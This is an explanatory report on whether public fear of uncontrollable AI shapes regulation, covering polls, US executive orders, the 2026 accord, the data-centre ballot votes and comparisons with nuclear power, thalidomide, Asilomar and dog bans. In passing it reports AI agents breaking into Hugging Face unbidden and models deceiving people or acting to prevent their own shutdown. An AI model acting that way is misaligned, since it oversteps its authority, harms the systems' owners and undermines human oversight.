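The experiment provides little evidence about fear of losing control of AI in particular, because its plans concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, where people might want safety because they fear unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who were already fearful with people who were not, rather than making anyone more or less afraid, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

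### Fear of losing control and support for rules

In a June 2023 telephone survey for the German federal government, about 70% of 1,506 respondents aged 14 and over agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, including 40% who agreed strongly.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others. Fear of losing control was closely linked to people's views of the EU's AI regulation, then still a proposal. Of those who felt the fear strongly, 48% said the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that fear.

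On the researchers' measure of influence, fear of uncontrollable AI scored 87.7% for opinions about whether the EU's rules were strict enough, but only 0.4% for support for having legal requirements at all. The high score doesn't mean that fear determined people's opinions, since 35% of the most fearful people thought the EU's rules were appropriate. One reason for the low score is that about 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements, which left little disagreement for fear to explain. In Germany, this fear seems to separate people who want tougher rules from those content with moderate ones.

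The study shows only an association. Fear may lead people to want stricter rules, but believing the rules are weak may also make people fear AI, and a general distrust of technology could cause both. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU's regulation, so many who called it too weak may have been expressing unease about AI rather than judging the text.

### What people know about AI

The evidence is mixed on whether teaching people about AI reduces their fear of it, as it should if they fear AI only because they don't understand it. One reason is that people are poor judges of their own knowledge. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that 70% of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

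Researchers at Rutgers University tested such claims in July 2026 by asking 5,154 adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics, but the average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

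Another survey suggests that better-informed people are more afraid. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, grouped 2,000 adults by their scores on a quiz about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77% thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman systems, compared with 52% of low scorers.

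But the quiz partly measured the fear it was supposed to explain. To score well, people had to agree that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and someone who believes those things will naturally worry more about control. By contrast, 46% of people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the survey.

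People who often use AI tend to be less anxious about it. In Navigator Research's October survey, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who rarely or never used AI. This might be because familiarity reassures people or because anxious people avoid AI. Still, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all Americans. Wider use of AI may therefore reduce anxiety without much reducing support for regulation.

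### Warnings, news and films

Few researchers have tested what changes these views. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers show people different information and compare their answers. Almost none of the research covered artificial general intelligence, the kind of system at the centre of most fears about control.

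News coverage can have some effect. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe. But someone who becomes more worried might still not support a law if they conclude that only engineers can help, or that the government would make things worse.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the people in Politico's poll thought that leaders who warned AI could kill humanity believed it, and only 26% called the warnings marketing, according to The Express Tribune. People may believe someone they distrust if the statement seems to go against the speaker's interests. But they can think a warning is sincere without agreeing with it, and neither poll measured whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind.

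Films give people a familiar picture of the danger. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that". His answer shows that a film can supply an example of the danger without being the source of the worry. Researchers could test whether films, news or warnings change support for regulation by randomly assigning people to see a film scene, a report on the July break-in, a warning from an AI executive, or nothing. They could then ask everyone about a specific bill and its costs, and ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

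## Whether public fear changes the law

By the end of 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on losing control of AI, although most Americans had told pollsters since 2023 that it might threaten humanity. But two presidents had signed executive orders directing federal agencies on AI, which a later president can cancel. Three states had passed laws on the most advanced models, and voters in dozens of towns had restricted data centres. Fear of runaway AI contributed to some of these decisions, but expert warnings, lobbying, electricity prices and worries about hackers often mattered more.

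### How a fear becomes law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change the law and others do not. He described a focusing event as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Politicians and the public learn about it at the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to settle the matter quietly.

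His cases included oil spills. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act within a year and a half of the accident. The spill had raised the issue's salience, or how much people cared about it compared with other issues. Congress already had bills to work from, and politicians who had resisted them now risked being blamed for the next spill.

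A proposal has to be ready because public attention usually fades before anyone can write one. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised around the problem and had measures to propose. Someone in office also has to gain from acting, whether in votes, credit or an advantage over a rival.

A bill to regulate AI can fail even when the public fears the technology. Companies that would bear the cost can lobby against it or fund candidates who oppose it. Legislators may worry that regulation would let China take the lead in AI, and a president can veto any bill they pass.

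Political scientists disagree about how often the public overcomes such obstacles. Paul Burstein (2003) reviewed earlier research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* and concluded that opinion usually does influence policy, especially on salient issues. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the influence of wealthy people and organised interests. But average and wealthy citizens often want the same thing, so policy can match public opinion without being caused by it. The public's influence on AI law is similarly hard to isolate, because the public, many scientists and some companies have all asked for rules.

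The break-in at Hugging Face fits only part of Birkland's description. It was sudden, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it injured nobody, produced no pictures and mainly affected one company. The news also came out in pieces over about six weeks. Even so, AI rose sharply among voters' priorities in Navigator Research's polls that autumn.

### 2023: warnings, an order and a summit

The first burst of government action on AI followed warnings rather than a disaster. Scientists and company heads signed the open letters of March and May 2023, when polls already showed wide concern about AI. But few voters treated AI as urgent, and it still ranked low among voters' priorities at the end of 2025.

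The White House called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, and in July seven companies promised to test their models before release. On 30 October, President Biden signed executive order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and safety test results. The order's definition of a risky model included one that could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, so the fear of uncontrollable AI did appear in an official text. But the definition also covered weapons and cyberattacks, and much of the order concerned discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs.

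A film may have added to Biden's worries. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which destroys a submarine and its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not been concerned before, he "saw plenty more to worry about". But the film is a weak explanation for the White House's action on AI, because it opened in July, two months after the White House had met the companies. Reed also said Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, which are examples of misuse.

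British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and in June he announced the Bletchley summit. He had a reason to act besides fear, since he wanted Britain to become a centre for AI safety. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which created no legal duties.

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and a burden on innovation, but there is no sign that Americans had become less afraid of AI.

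### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

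The fight was much closer than the final vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment a few days after agreeing to a compromise with Cruz for a five-year ban with exceptions. She had backed out of the deal, saying the wording could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state had already passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Without her, the ban's supporters expected to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove the clause.

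Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House's ban, and 17 Republican governors had asked the Senate to drop it. They wanted to keep their states' powers and their existing laws, including laws on fake images and child safety. People who feared runaway AI also opposed the ban, in a coalition with musicians, parents' groups and defenders of states' rights. The ban might well have failed even without those who feared runaway AI.

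The Senate vote created no new rule for AI companies but left states free to write their own. In December 2025, Trump tried another route by signing executive order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order was weaker than the measure the Senate had rejected because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### An executive order about hacking

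Trump's order on advanced models followed a warning from Anthropic, which told officials in April 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that criminals could use to attack important computer networks. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington. Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" in the warning, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

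The industry then helped to weaken the response. Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model before release (TechTarget, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June, executive order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

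The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to devise secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

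Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* presents the order as a break with the earlier hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service sees more continuity because the scheme is voluntary, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to security against cyberattacks.

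Trump signed the order more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that event cannot explain it. The order is also mainly about misuse. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Whether Washington is holding back new models

The administration has gone beyond its voluntary order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to set binding safety standards, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Two cases from June 2026 are well enough documented to test the claim.

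The first concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards that the company had just released to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic would need permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It switched both models off for everyone. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

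Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At first, only about 20 customers, each approved by the administration, could use Sol, its most advanced version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Sam Altman as saying that thorough safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the government picking the customers". The public later got access to the model.

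These cases support ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria. Anthropic said the directive did not explain the national security concern, and Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, found no clear rule for which customers qualified. The phrase "regularly preventing" is harder to defend. The government forced one company to withdraw models already released and delayed another company's launch, and both restrictions were temporary. Companies may have dropped other releases after private objections, but two public cases in one month do not establish a regular practice.

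Public fear seems to have had little to do with either decision. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials on the day of the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But people close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved it days before its release. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry thought the order had a factual basis.

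Politics may also have influenced the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic and says it is hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. ARI's proposal would add such a process. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

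### An accord instead of a statute

By September, the conditions for a federal law looked better. OpenAI and METR had published their accounts of the break-in, voters were giving AI higher priority, and members of both parties had bills ready. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes opposition from Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America "our edge to China" and that companies could police themselves.

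Some Republicans disagreed. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Josh Hawley promoted his and Richard Blumenthal's bill for federal tests of advanced models, including tests for loss of control. But no bill had enough support to pass, and several senators said that AI rules barely came up at a Republican policy lunch that week.

The companies got the arrangement that Johnson had described. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. *Trump's AI "constitution"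 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The summer's incidents probably influenced the wording. The companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what OpenAI's agents had done. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a standard test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could choose an easier test than its rivals. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. A voluntary deal can lead to a law, but it can also reduce the pressure to pass one.

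California and New York passed their laws on frontier developers in 2025, before the break-in, and Illinois has since passed Senate Bill 315. The 2026 incidents may have helped protect these laws from federal attack, but they cannot have inspired the first two.

### What voters rejected in November

Voters had a direct say on data centres, one part of the AI industry, in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Towns and cities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them, and 40 of the results favoured new limits, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

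Every count shows a heavy defeat for the industry, though the totals differ because people counted different things at different times. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave an early count of 45 measures, of which 33 had passed and six more seemed likely to. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approved restrictions. The election website Ballotpedia included votes from earlier in the year and found that 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

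An NBC News exit poll seems to connect this result with AI more broadly, although its question combined AI and data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. A voter who feared human extinction and one who feared a higher electricity bill could both have answered "crucial".

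The wording of the measures is a better guide to what voters were deciding. Many applied only to sites above a certain power demand, often 25 megawatts, and some lasted only for a limited time, such as 180 days. The National Law Review lists power demand, size, local incentives and community input among the common themes. A 25-megawatt limit treats a building that streams films the same as one that trains a frontier model, and it does not make the model easier to control.

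Voters' own explanations also point mostly to local harms. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65% opposed having one built in their community. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the reasons that people offered in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
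| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

The 13% includes people who distrust the industry for any reason, so fewer than 13% mentioned losing control of AI. Electricity bills may have mattered more to voters than the survey suggests. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time" (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In Ohio, which had about half of the measures, voters worried about energy costs, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

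CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so some people may have voted against one to object to AI in general. But even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, described the vote as a reaction to lost jobs, energy prices and the power of big technology companies.

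The local results also show that organised interests can lose. Technology companies and their allies outspent the citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group that Capital B cites. Politicians noticed the public mood before election day. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to lead AI development, but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called for a moratorium.

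The measures may have less effect than the margins suggest. According to WVXU, most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will probably go ahead. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites analysts who think developers may move to other states.

### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and several of their plans deal directly with loss of control. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that can improve themselves until the government has put safeguards in place.

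Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Without Republican support, the Democrats' 56 senators would fall short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

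Democrats also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may reach agreement more easily because it includes members of both parties and has no power to pass bills. It plans to help write legislation and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

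The Senate moved faster on electricity. On 9 November, six days after the election, it voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from energy costs linked to data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election did not prompt it. But it had enough support from both parties to get past the obstacles in the Senate, and no bill on losing control of AI has reached that point.

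States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Trump cannot veto a state law, though his administration can challenge one in court.

### Britain and China

In Britain, neither public concern nor official expertise has produced a law on frontier models. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the public strongly favours safety, and the government has had its AI Security Institute since 2023. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law. Britain has no presidential veto, so its delay suggests that a government can fail to act on public concern even when it has the votes to pass a law. The British government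 may fear driving away investment or diverging from US policy.

China, by contrast, has binding rules, although Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found no clear public demand there for safety over innovation. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require some services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They also forbid content that threatens the state or social stability, so the government's interest in controlling information explains them better than fear of uncontrollable AI. A 2024 Chinese safety framework lists AI escaping human control as a future risk, but companies do not have to follow it.

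The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, and it postponed some of the Act's duties in the summer of 2026, just as news of escaped agents was spreading.

### What evidence would show cause

The data-centre measures are the clearest case of law following public opinion, because voters made the rules themselves. It is much harder to show that the public caused a decision by a legislature or a president. For example, a law passed after an incident may result more from a company's warning or a change of government.

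One way to find out whether public fear changes the law is to compare drafts of the same bill. The FRONTIER Act dates from before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Trahan was rewriting it afterwards. Even if notes or interviews showed that her staff expanded the bill's incident reporting because of the break-in, that would not show that public fear was responsible. Trahan might have reacted to the technical reports in the same way if no voter had read them.

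Researchers could also compare legislators. If public fear changes the law, members whose districts became more afraid of losing control of AI should become more likely to support rules addressing that risk than colleagues from the same party with similar donors whose districts changed less. Testing this would require local polls with separate questions about control, jobs and electricity bills, which the national exit poll did not include.

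An experiment would give stronger evidence. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people across New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the local results to a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Researchers could repeat this before a state votes on a frontier AI bill, sending randomly chosen legislators their constituents' views on losing control of AI. If those legislators voted differently from the rest, it would show that public opinion had an effect, at least when legislators knew what it was.

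## How fear-driven rules turned out for other technologies

Congress has passed no law on losing control of AI, so nobody can yet measure the effects of one. Supporters and opponents of strict rules argue from older technologies instead. Opponents cite nuclear reactors that became too expensive to build and medicines that never reached patients. Supporters cite the approval that every new drug needs, or the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 until they had agreed on precautions. Britain's ban on certain types of dog comes up less often, but it is a clear test of regulating something by its type rather than by its behavior or owner.

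### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear plant on the verge of meltdown, opened in the United States in March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was hurt, but the accident spread panic across the country and orders for new reactors dwindled to zero, according to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, demanded safety changes, even at plants already half built. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) cites an estimate that these changes added 10% to a new plant's labour costs and 15% to its material costs.

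Costs had been climbing long before the accident, so people dispute how much of the rise to blame on it. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an early report of a 15–20% rise in the year to March 1968. Plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Regulation also grew, from 21 official guides on design and construction in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some of the new rules filled serious gaps. Designers had not accounted for earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near California's San Andreas Fault.

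*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72% of the rise in a standard design's cost between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration. Crews also installed steel and concrete much more slowly after Three Mile Island. Workers at the time complained of missing tools, crowded sites and clashing schedules. Mid-project rule changes and poor management each caused some of this disorder. MPR News' *Building costs rise at US nuclear sites* (2012) adds that utilities designed plants while building them and that interest rates soared.

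IFP cites Eash-Gates and colleagues for the claim that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1988. Their figure covers only safety staff interfering with work on the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, between 1976 and 2017. The direct costs they studied for that building made up only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

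Comparing countries might help, since regulators elsewhere reacted differently to Three Mile Island. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that costs rose dramatically only in the United States and that plants under construction in 1979 were affected most. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows those plants taking roughly 13 to 17 years to build, while French costs rose more modestly. But *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) criticizes the research behind this comparison for choosing its data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. That research also leaves out interest, which grows with every year of delay.

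Regulation clearly made American reactors more expensive, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the increase it caused. The cost studies also leave out any accidents the rules may have prevented, so they cannot show whether the rules were worth it.

### Germany closes its reactors

After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newest reactors, but within weeks it took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline. By May it had decided to close all 17 by 2022.

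In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a statistical model on hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2017, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that air pollution from burning more coal and gas killed more than 1,100 additional people a year. They put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths.

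The estimated death toll depends on the method. Jarvis and colleagues also made an estimate using pollution monitors near the plants, counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres. This put mortality costs at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At the value they put on a life, the lower figure represents about 540 deaths a year. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the overall cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. It still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

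If Germany had kept its reactors, it might have built less wind and solar power and so still burned some coal. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that the result holds even after allowing for this. A better objection is that the government could have closed coal plants before reactors. If so, the deaths came from the order in which it closed its power stations as well as from the fear of reactors.

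In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the policy. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular power station. This resembles probability neglect, but it also makes the policy hard to correct, because the people it harms do not know that it harmed them.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Around 1960, pregnant women in many countries took thalidomide, a sedative, and gave birth to babies with severe deformities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug, so it was never on general sale in the United States. Congress nevertheless responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the amendments also required them to prove that it worked.

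The rule did not match the fear very well, because thalidomide worked as a sedative but harmed the babies of women who took it. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, say the new law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy. That may be too harsh, since the amendments also tightened control over experiments on patients, and American doctors had given some women thalidomide as a trial drug.

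In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's effect by counting the drugs that companies introduced before and after it. Some were new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. Most of the others combined or repackaged existing drugs.

| Introduced per year | 1951–1954 | 1955–1958 | 1959–1962 | 1963–1966 | 1967–1970 |
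|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Peltzman used experts' ratings of drugs to check whether the fall in new drugs had kept out only useless ones. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports that Peltzman found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs.

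This finding rests on a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the law's effect from everything else that changed in the 1960s. For example, the number of other new drugs was already falling before 1962. Thalidomide itself may also have made companies more careful, or they may have run out of easy discoveries. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs became harder to find in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

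According to a 1977 essay republished by the Cato Institute, such research met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. The essay also concedes that the right balance depends on values that are hard to measure or agree on. Some patients may accept a longer wait to be sure a drug works, but a dying patient may not.

Congress and the FDA have kept the requirement to prove that drugs work, but have changed how companies meet it. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the rapid approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits". An expert agency can therefore move quickly when everyone can see the harm from delay, but the people whom an undiscovered drug would have saved cannot press it to do so.

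### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe, such as a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, and that it might escape the laboratory. Nobody had seen this happen. On 26 July 1974, a group of scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments.

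The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause in recombinant DNA research the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and says everyone complied. About 150 scientists, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

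In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, turned many of Asilomar's principles into rules that the researchers it funded had to follow. On the day it issued them, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council later allowed the work under local rules.

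NIH relaxed its guidelines as experience accumulated and the feared organisms did not appear. It might have done so faster if the 1976 text had set out a clear process for revision. Proposals to loosen the rules could look like attempts to break them, and some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator. The big changes came only in the early 1980s. Even so, the episode probably set research back by no more than two or three years.

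Some people take the absence of an accident as proof that the fear was baseless, and others as proof that caution worked. It is consistent with both views. In the guidelines' favour, they imposed little burden, and NIH gave them up when the evidence changed. They also did not destroy the business side of the field. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976.

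### Britain's banned dogs

In 1991, after several widely reported attacks on children, Britain's Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act. It banned four types of dog bred for fighting: the pit bull terrier, the Japanese tosa, the fila brasileiro and the dogo argentino. *Breed Specific Legislation*, by the RSPCA, the country's largest animal welfare charity, describes the Act as one of the first laws in the world to target particular breeds.

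A review five years later found no significant reduction in bites, according to the veterinary associations BVA and BSAVA (2023). Hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from 4,110 to 7,227 a year between 2005 and 2015, according to Vet Times' *New report slams Dangerous Dogs Act*. The MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee said in *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018) that yearly deaths had also continued to rise.

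Critics say the law targets dogs when it should target their owners. *Dangerous dogs*, by the breeders' organisation The Kennel Club, blames owners who train their dogs to be aggressive or do not train them properly, and sums up its position as "deed not breed". The RSPCA points out that 53 of the 62 dogs involved in deaths between 1989 and 2017 did not belong to a banned type.

Rebecca Brown, an Oxford ethicist, questions whether such figures show that banned dogs are no more dangerous than others. The nine banned dogs made up 15% of the total, so if banned types were only 1% of Britain's dogs, they would be heavily overrepresented. A pit bull can also clearly do more damage than a toy poodle. The ban may have prevented some of the worst attacks even though the total number of bites rose. Bites could still rise because people can buy other large dogs and because most bites come from breeds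 that nobody would think of banning.

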